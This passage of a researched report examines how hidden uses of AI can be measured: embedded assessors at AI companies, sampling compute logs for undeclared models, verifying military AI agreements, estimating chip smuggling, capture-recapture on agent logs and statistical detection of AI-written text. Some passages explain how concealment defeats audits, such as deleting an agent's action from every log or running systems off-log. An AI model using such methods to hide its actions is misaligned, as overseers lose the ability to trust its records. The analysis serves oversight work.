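| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories | OpenAI may request it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will read only about released models. This restriction matters most for measuring hidden deployment. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, which is useful because readers can see from the refusals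 where to look next.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

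NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about retaliation may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

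Transluce says its access is not employee-like. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. His criticism seems right, based on the published terms.

### Whether an invited auditor can show that nothing is missing

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and too little independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's most critical findings about the August risk report, and those findings count against the idea that METR simply approves what it sees. The point about authority still holds, because a bank can't ask its resident examiners to leave, although Anthropic has compared the arrangement to theirs.

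METR has openly acknowledged that depending on a company's consent can constrain an assessor. In a pilot in February and March 2026, it assessed the risks of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It did so partly to preserve its working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

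Silent exits would make concealment particularly hard to measure. The companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, and readers would see reports only on those that stayed.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. More authority wouldn't solve this problem. A financial auditor checks accounts against established standards, whereas an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that more people can examine it.

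Finding undeclared systems is easier than judging how dangerous a model is, and financial auditing offers a method for it. An auditor can check that the items on a list exist by looking for each one, but this can't reveal items that were left off the list. To look for omissions, the auditor has to start from a separate source, such as bank statements or delivery records, and trace each entry back to the list.

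In an AI company, the separate record could be the log of jobs run on its chips. An auditor would draw jobs at random and ask which declared model each one belonged to. If a share *f* of the jobs belongs to an undeclared system, the probability that a random sample of *n* jobs includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

An auditor who samples 300 jobs at random from a company's log has a 95% chance of drawing at least one from a hidden system if that system accounts for 1% of all jobs, but only a 26% chance if it accounts for 0.1%. The auditor would still have to recognise that the job didn't match its label. If the company runs the hidden system on a cluster that it leaves out of the log, no sample from the log will include the system's jobs, however large the sample is.

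To close that gap, the auditor would need to compare the log with evidence that the company can't easily edit, such as chip sales, cloud bills and electricity meter readings. METR studied Anthropic's data on the computing power used for training, but to estimate the pace of progress, not to search for undeclared models. So Brundage and colleagues still seem right that nobody can yet rule out significant deception by a company.

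A regulator with legal powers could demand records from chip sellers and cloud providers as well as from the developer, and could punish a false declaration. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Legal powers would cover companies within a government's jurisdiction, but they would reveal little about the government's own secret programmes unless it also let someone audit those, and nothing about a foreign army's.

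## The case that many uses of AI cannot be verified

Sceptics say that even an honest army that let auditors in might be unable to prove how it uses AI, because so much depends on software. With a few hours' notice of an inspection, an army could copy a forbidden program to a portable drive, delete it from the machines inspectors will see, and reinstall it after they leave.

A drone that finds and tracks a vehicle, then waits for an operator to approve the attack, may have the same wings, camera and processor as one that attacks without waiting. The two may differ only in their settings. Software that recommends targets in a command centre looks the same whether officers study each recommendation or accept them all.

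Nuclear inspectors can plan around the days or months a state would need to make weapon components. Reinstalling an AI program takes minutes, so even a flawless inspection would show only what the machine contained that day. The sceptics' argument is weaker for training large models, because monitors may be able to track the chips and electricity that training requires. But a trained model can run on very little hardware, which is enough for many military uses.

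### Why more access may not help

More access would help inspectors catch cheating, but states often refuse it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. The rival needs a good enough chance of catching cheating to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But inspectors may also learn things that would help in a war, such as where a base is weak. The security requirement is that they not learn so much that the rival would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

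The transparency requirement can be put as a calculation. In each period, the state can pay a cost *k* for a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to it than getting caught and punished, and keeping the deal is worth up to *S*. The state loses *S* if the attempt succeeds, because in the model everyone then learns of the new weapon, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it, which happens with probability *τ*. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the deal deters cheating if

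[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain from cheating is 4, and to deter it the rival must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If only the chance of success changes, rising to 20%, the expected gain is 9 and the required detection rate is 88%. Software can be changed quickly, so deterring cheating on AI probably requires a detection rate near the high end. Secret software might also stay secret after it succeeds, which would remove one penalty for cheating. However, it would bring no bargaining advantage until its owner revealed it.

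A state's security needs limit how much inspection it can accept. If a rival needs an 88% detection rate, but any access that allows more than 60% would expose the state's air defences, no deal can satisfy both sides. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors are looking for and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Plants that produce the material are large, few and slow, so inspectors need to visit only a handful of sites. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, resembles ordinary explosives testing and could happen at many military bases. AI targeting is more like turning the material into a weapon than producing it. Coe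 and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian.

Their historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden weapons before, so the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them. The trade-off can therefore make an innocent state look guilty.

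The trade-off doesn't rule out every agreement. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Late in the Cold War, the superpowers came to see the trade-off as milder for intermediate-range missiles and accepted inspections in a treaty that banned the missiles. Sceptics of AI verification have to show that targeting software is a harder case than those missiles.

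### Inspecting a targeting system

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every target that an AI system proposed. An army could offer inspectors several kinds of access, but the more useful kinds would tend to do the army more harm.

| What inspectors see | What it would show about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The outside of a drone | Almost nothing | Little that satellites and air shows don't |
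| A drill with the system | That it can wait for a person's approval | Procedures and reaction times |
| The software | Whether it has a mode that skips approval | How to deceive or jam it |
| Records of real strikes | Whether someone approved each target, and how quickly | Intelligence sources, tactics and future targets |

Even the records might not show whether an officer thought about each decision. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name, as B. described doing with Lavender, would leave a complete set of approvals. A treaty could demand a minimum time for each decision, but officers could wait until it had passed without thinking.

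Better analysis helps both monitors and spies. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about new technologies in general, including small satellites and AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies it to agreements on AI. A state deciding what to share must consider what a rival could infer from the data now and what future AI systems could infer from stored copies. Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying makes a state share less, its rival remains in doubt and asks for more, and the request increases the fear. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

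### Which capabilities stay hidden

The theory of concealment suggests that the trade-off is worst for the systems outsiders know least about. Green and Long argue that states tend to reveal capabilities that they can duplicate and that rivals may struggle to counter. If they are right, the capabilities that stay hidden are disproportionately hard to replace and easy to defeat. Duplication presumably matters because a state that can replace a capability loses less when a rival neutralises it.

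An army might have 20 secret AI systems, of which 10 are robust and 10 are fragile, meaning a rival could easily counter them. If it reveals six robust systems and one fragile one, outsiders may conclude that its AI is very hard to defeat, even though nine of the 13 systems still hidden are fragile.

A targeting model may well be one of the fragile ones. Once a rival learns which features the model looks for, it can repaint vehicles, build decoys or move equipment under cover. Letting inspectors examine such a model could ruin it, so the army has the strongest reason to refuse inspection of the systems it has hidden. The risk of copying also discourages disclosure, since software spreads more easily than submarines do. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that technology will spread once a state reveals a clandestine capability.

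The theory also allows for exceptions, since an army that could retrain its model within days of a rival adapting to it would lose little by revealing it. And the theory doesn't imply that unseen systems are formidable, because many may work only while they are secret.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

An understanding between the United States and China tests the sceptics' case. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI.

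Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the interview. In the broadest, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the narrowest, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

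China's written account of the talks, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the talks, neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

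An earlier understanding is better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House published that wording and an official Chinese summary echoed it. Outsiders could at least compare those two texts. For Shenzhen, they have an American official's interview and a Chinese text on a broader subject.

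The two governments may also define autonomy differently. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it is running. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not meet that definition, so China could use one and sincerely deny having an autonomous weapon. The United States also has room for interpretation, since Bessent did not define "major" or "involved".

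The versions differ in how easily a state could break them. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and these might already breach the broadest version. A breach of the narrowest version is hard to imagine, because a major operation involves thousands of people.

The middle version forbids something a state might really do, but outsiders would struggle to see it. If software launched a large missile strike on its own, satellites would show the missiles but not who or what approved the strike. A very fast response might suggest that nobody had time to decide, but an officer could have approved the targets in advance. Better evidence would come from drones that kept choosing targets after jamming cut their radio links, or from software recovered from wreckage. A rival is unlikely to get either before a war.

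In peacetime, monitors would depend mostly on spies and defectors. If monitors had a 5% chance of detecting a breach in a year, an analyst who initially thought a breach was 50% likely would still think it 49% likely after a year in which they detected nothing.

The Shenzhen understanding may still be useful. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) examines the arrangements that the United States and China made in September, including a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan notes that they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to a confidence-building measure than to arms control. A commander who wants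 to keep humans in charge could cite it in internal arguments, but a rival couldn't rely on it.

### The reply from Oxford and the Safe AI Forum

Verification researchers accept much of this argument for weapons but not for AI in general. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could check compliance. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes that a treaty may need to cover.

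| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One of their schemes for data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run privacy-preserving computations. As Lawfare explains, one side runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is valid. The other side sees the result but not the data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detecting cheating without giving the rival much it could use in a war.

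Harack and colleagues consider mobile devices with sensitive uses, such as weapons, the hardest cases to verify. A large military system that analyses intelligence in a known data centre might therefore be easier to verify than a drone, at least technically. But the army would have to allow a rival's equipment, or equipment the rival had helped to check, into one of its most secret buildings.

Four days after Bessent's interview, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It proposes turning general goals into concrete, checkable claims and discusses three complementary ways to verify them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly suggests the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, while keeping model weights,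 training data and unrelated details private.

The claim "Humans control our military AI" cannot be checked. A claim that is closer to checkable is "An authorised officer approved every strike in this log at least two minutes before launch". Each officer could sign approvals with a secret digital key. The army could then give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would reveal none of the contents but would expose any later change. At an agreed time, a program could read the log and output only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have examined the program and the computer it runs on beforehand.

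Such a system could prove much more about the log than about the war. The army might leave strikes out, a problem like the auditor's search for jobs missing from a company's records. Outside evidence could reduce it, since the rival could compare the number of entries with the strikes it had observed. A drone might also carry a second program that made no entries. Ruling that out would require inspectors to know what software every drone was running, which brings back the original trade-off. Finally, the officer who signed might not have looked at the target, and cryptography cannot solve that problem.

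### How much doubt an agreement can survive

Sceptics and optimists now agree more than their slogans suggest, since neither group expects inspectors to verify every use of AI. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms they discuss differ in maturity and need more research and testing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible, and that it would be enough to make cheating sufficiently detectable and unattractive. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this, but only where the temptation to cheat is small enough for the available monitoring. Nobody outside the armed forces can say with much confidence how large an advantage an army would gain by removing people from targeting decisions.

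It is also an open question whether monitoring can prove compliance without revealing military secrets when a powerful state is trying to extract them. Daley calls this ability "filterability" and would let the inspected state check what the monitors had collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards success against a hostile state as conjecture.

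Even accurate measurements of the leak rate and detection rate wouldn't settle how much risk a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the seismology. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

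Daley recommends that laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies test possible AI monitoring systems together before negotiators commit to positions. In the nuclear precedent, a group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the comprehensive test-ban treaty later adopted. An AI agreement would need results much sooner.

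## How much is missed: estimating the hidden total

For many questions, forecasters need to know only roughly how many hidden uses of AI there are, and can do without verifying each one. The simplest way to estimate the total is to divide the number of known cases by the share that investigators usually find. If they have found 50 cases and usually find a quarter of them, there are probably about 200 in total. Anyone using this method has to justify the share they assume.

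### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI made two estimates, one based on the chips that left legitimate supply chains and one based on the people who sell them in China.

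For the first, it collected 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the H100e total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other is Megaspeed, the importer that C4ADS also investigated. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

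Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware got there, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also cut the total by about 20% for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divided by a detection rate with a median of about 25%. Using the middle of each range gives

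(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e,

where the three numbers in brackets are for Supermicro, Megaspeed and the ten smaller cases. Epoch AI's own model draws every input at random many times, and gives a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate starts from the sellers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Typical values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. If sellers whom reporters could find handled 82% of the trade, as Epoch AI assumed, the total for 2024 would be about 145,000. Over both years, the full model gives a median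 of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then combined the two results into an estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known smuggling cases. As a separate check, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

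| Median estimate (range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | About 140,000 H100e, taken from CNAS | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about the number of sellers, for example, Epoch AI's figures could be wrong too.

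ChinaTalk had one independent check on its figures, but it does little to confirm the smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk put all the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100e, and a colleague's separate estimate, based on the needs of China's AI models, was almost the same. But smuggled chips were only about 16% of ChinaTalk's total. If the true smuggling figure were twice as high, the total would rise to about 3.3 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

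### An assumed detection rate

No one has measured what share of chip smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's estimate was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that fraud is a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is sensible, but chip smugglers face different investigators from tax evaders. Measuring the rate would require a smuggling network's full records, much as reporters needed the leaked Clearview records to test what police forces had told them.

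Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The result of the simplified calculation is sensitive to these values.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 260,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The discrepancy between the text and the footnote affects only the low end of the range. The larger problem is that the whole range, from 10% to 80%, is guesswork. Epoch AI acknowledges that the available evidence doesn't allow it to choose between those two figures with confidence.

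A detection rate should also include the date it was estimated, because cases can take a long time to become public. American officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Other cases from 2025 will presumably also surface late, so the share detected will rise even if investigators get no better at finding them.

The Supermicro case shows that an estimate can depend heavily on whether investigators happen to have found one large case yet. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e before news of the case to 312,000 after it. In the simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation, that one indictment accounts for about 340,000 of the 610,000. An allowance for undetected smuggling is supposed to cover such cases before anyone finds them, but this one was as large as the other 11 put together. The discovery could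 also have been a reason to raise the assumed detection rate, which would have brought the total back down.

Epoch AI's two estimates are a weaker check on each other than they seem, because five of the 12 diversion cases are also in its list of resale cases. They overlap because some news reports followed the same chips from the supplier to the buyer. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips were on sale in China over about three months of 2025. Some may have been in the Supermicro servers, but nobody can tell how many.

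This matters because Epoch AI combined the results by repeatedly drawing a number from each estimate and averaging the pair. When one draw is too high, the other is often too low, so the averages vary less than the individual draws. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only five and a half times for the combined estimate. The narrower interval would be justified if the two estimates' errors were unrelated. An analyst who thought either estimate might be right but couldn't say which would have a 90% interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

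The published interval leaves wide uncertainty about how much outsiders miss. The 282,000 H100e in public allegations would be 97% of the total at the bottom of the interval and 18% at the top. Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its model leaves a 5% chance that it is below 290,000. The allegations make large-scale smuggling very likely, and 660,000 is a reasonable central guess for the total.

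### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists can estimate a hidden total without assuming a detection rate. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch another group. They use the marked share of the second group to estimate what share of the population they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used with lists of cases in place of catches.

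Suppose journalists know of 40 secret deployments and a regulator knows of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The journalists have found 12 of the regulator's 30, or 40%. If they are equally good at finding the rest, their 40 cases are 40% of the total, which is therefore 100. In general,

total = (cases on list one × cases on list two) / cases on both.

The two lists together contain 58 different cases, so an estimated total of 100 leaves 42 on neither list. The uncertainty is large because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

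*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, a medical study that used the method, sets out four conditions. The population must be clearly defined and closed, researchers must be able to match cases across the lists, the lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on each list.

Copying between lists breaks the third condition. Suppose the regulator reads the newspapers and adds ten new cases from the journalists' list to its 30. It now has 40 cases, 22 of them shared, and the formula gives 40 × 40 / 22, or about 73. The true number is still 100, but the extra overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are. If journalists instead avoided cases the regulator was already handling, the overlap with its original 30 might fall to six, and the estimate would rise to 200.

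The epidemiology paper *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) warns that when one source refers people to another, the usual capture-recapture models can give seriously biased totals. With a third list, researchers can estimate how far any two of the lists depend on each other, but they still need an assumption about how all three interact, which the data can't test.

The choice of model can also affect the estimate. Silverman had used six lists to estimate for the British government that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. When Silverman re-examined that estimate (*Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, 2019), a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. Binette and Steorts (*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, 2021) suggest testing the method on parts of the data where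 the true number is known. For example, an analyst could treat everyone on the police list as the whole population, estimate its size from the other lists, and compare the result with the true number.

A test on AI agents shows that the method can fail badly without any obvious sign. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate program kept the true count of actions. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the relays for two activity logs at the same time, so both logs lost records. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them were in no log. Using only the two activity logs, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, and the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Because the logs had failed together, their overlap revealed little about what both had missed.

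Adding a third record, of what the agents had changed by the end of the session, greatly improved the estimates. The interval then contained the true value in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had discarded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures still gives a success rate of 90%. But when a simulation removed from the logs another fifth of the actions that the third record couldn't show, the success rate fell to 19%. The intervals were hardly any wider, so an analyst would have had no warning of the failures.

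An auditor inside an AI company could use this method to estimate how many of its agents' actions went unrecorded by accident. It would work much worse against a company that was hiding something, since anyone who deletes an action from one log will probably delete it from the others.

Public records of AI incidents also fail the independence test. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, but the two probably draw on much of the same news coverage, so they tend to miss the same incidents. A total estimated from their overlap would therefore be too low.

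Chip smuggling meets hardly any of the conditions. Epoch AI's diversion list has 12 cases and its resale list names six sellers. Five are on both, largely because the same reports were used for both lists, so the formula's estimate is unreliable. It gives 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 smuggling operations in all, which would mean that investigators had missed almost nothing.

The cases also range from a student with six chips to Supermicro with about 80,000, so they almost certainly didn't all have the same chance of being discovered. Even a correct count of smuggling operations wouldn't show how many chips were smuggled. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem by estimating both how many shipwrecks and other deadly incidents went unreported and how many people died in each. Researchers could do the same for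 chips if they had several independent sources and many more cases.

### Measuring AI writing without accusing anyone

Researchers have had more success with hidden uses of AI that are common and leave small traces. Language models, for example, favour certain words. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) found that "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely as before to appear in a sentence in reviews for ICLR 2024, an AI research conference, and "commendable" about 10 times as likely.

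A word like this is useless for catching an individual. Suppose it appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 11% of those that a model writes. In a collection of 1,000 sentences, of which a model wrote 100, the word will appear in about 11 of the model's sentences and 9 of the human ones. Nearly half the sentences it flags are innocent. Yet the share of the whole collection that a model wrote follows from the rates alone:

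AI share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate) = (2% − 1%) / (11% − 1%) = 10%.

Liang and colleagues used the frequencies of all adjectives to estimate how much peer-review text was written by AI. They measured how often each adjective appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT, then had a model review the same papers under the same instructions and measured its adjectives too. They then calculated which mixture of the two best matched reviews written after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. They found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

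The same approach works on organisations. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by September 2024 AI had written or altered about 24% of the text in corporate press releases on one distribution service, and about 14% in United Nations press releases. For corporate releases from before ChatGPT, the method wrongly gave 2% to 3%, which indicates the size of its error. Growth in these estimates had levelled off by 2024, possibly because adoption had slowed or because newer models had become harder to detect.

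Newer studies of scientific papers give much higher figures. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025 had signs of AI help. They counted the papers that contained certain words at least once. For example, past trends suggested that 33% of abstracts that month would contain "these", but 50% did. Even if every abstract AI helped write contained the word, AI must have helped with at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 25%, of them. Combining many such words gives higher minimums, and Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest reliable one as their estimate.

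Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found a flaw in applying this method to full papers. When they tried it on neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it indicated AI help in 51% of astronomy papers, because papers had grown longer and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. Biomedical papers may not have grown in the same way, but the 89% now looks less reliable. Holzwarth and colleagues also tested random extracts of 255 words, which removes the effect of length. By that measure, AI had helped with 67% of abstracts in December 2025, so AI help was probably very common even with length accounted for.

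Saad and Ting estimated from the frequency of marker words that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI help, with a statistical margin of 8 percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is how often astronomers would use these words today if language models didn't exist, which nobody can observe. Other plausible assumptions about this rate raise the estimate to as much as 80%.

The traces are also fading. In 2023, papers written with AI help used the marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate, but by 2026 the figure was only 1.5 times. Authors dropped "delve", for example, because it had become notorious. Saad and Ting could allow for this change because 392 papers disclosed AI help, which gave them an up-to-date sample of such writing. A researcher without such a sample could see fewer marker words and wrongly conclude that AI use had fallen.

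Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed AI help, or about one for every 66 that showed signs of it, so voluntary disclosure had a detection rate of around 1.5%. Almost all the disclosures were about grammar and language editing, which few people would try hard to hide. People are probably no more likely to disclose uses that could lose them a contract or a job.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, applied such tests to governments. They ran more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker helped to fund the study. Unlike the methods above, Pangram scores each document separately, and the researchers then averaged the scores. Almost none of the text looked AI-written in 2021. By 2026, an average of 5% did in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones, but the margins of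 error are too wide to say which country used more AI. The average reached 10% in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, and 13% in documents from China's internet regulator.

American agencies' AI inventories leave out the Pentagon, so signs of AI use in an army journal's articles are new information. They show that people who write for the journal use chatbots, but they show nothing about how the army chooses targets.

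Evasion is also easy. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share of congressional press releases containing at least one long dash, a habit of some chatbots, rose from about 13% to 24.8%, but a press office could remove that signal in an afternoon. Detectors that weigh many features are harder to evade. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) built one and measured its false positives on texts from just before ChatGPT's release. It found that undisclosed AI writing rose steadily in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022.

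### Asking people who would rather not say

Much AI use leaves no public text, and asking people may be the only way to learn about it. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users surveyed online (62%) admitted they had concealed their use of a chatbot from someone. Other people will lie if the truth could get them into trouble.

A list experiment lets people report sensitive AI use without exposing themselves. Researchers randomly split people into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, perhaps three, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI on confidential files". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 1.64, about 14% of people have used AI on confidential files, though nobody knows which people. *Hidden Topics* (2026) gives two conditions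 for this to work: adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report the count truthfully.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questioning with a list experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment, with 1,996 other workers, produced an estimate of 14.2%. The difference was too small to show that anonymity had made people more honest. The list experiment had a wider margin of error, despite including four times as many people, because the harmless statements on the list add noise.

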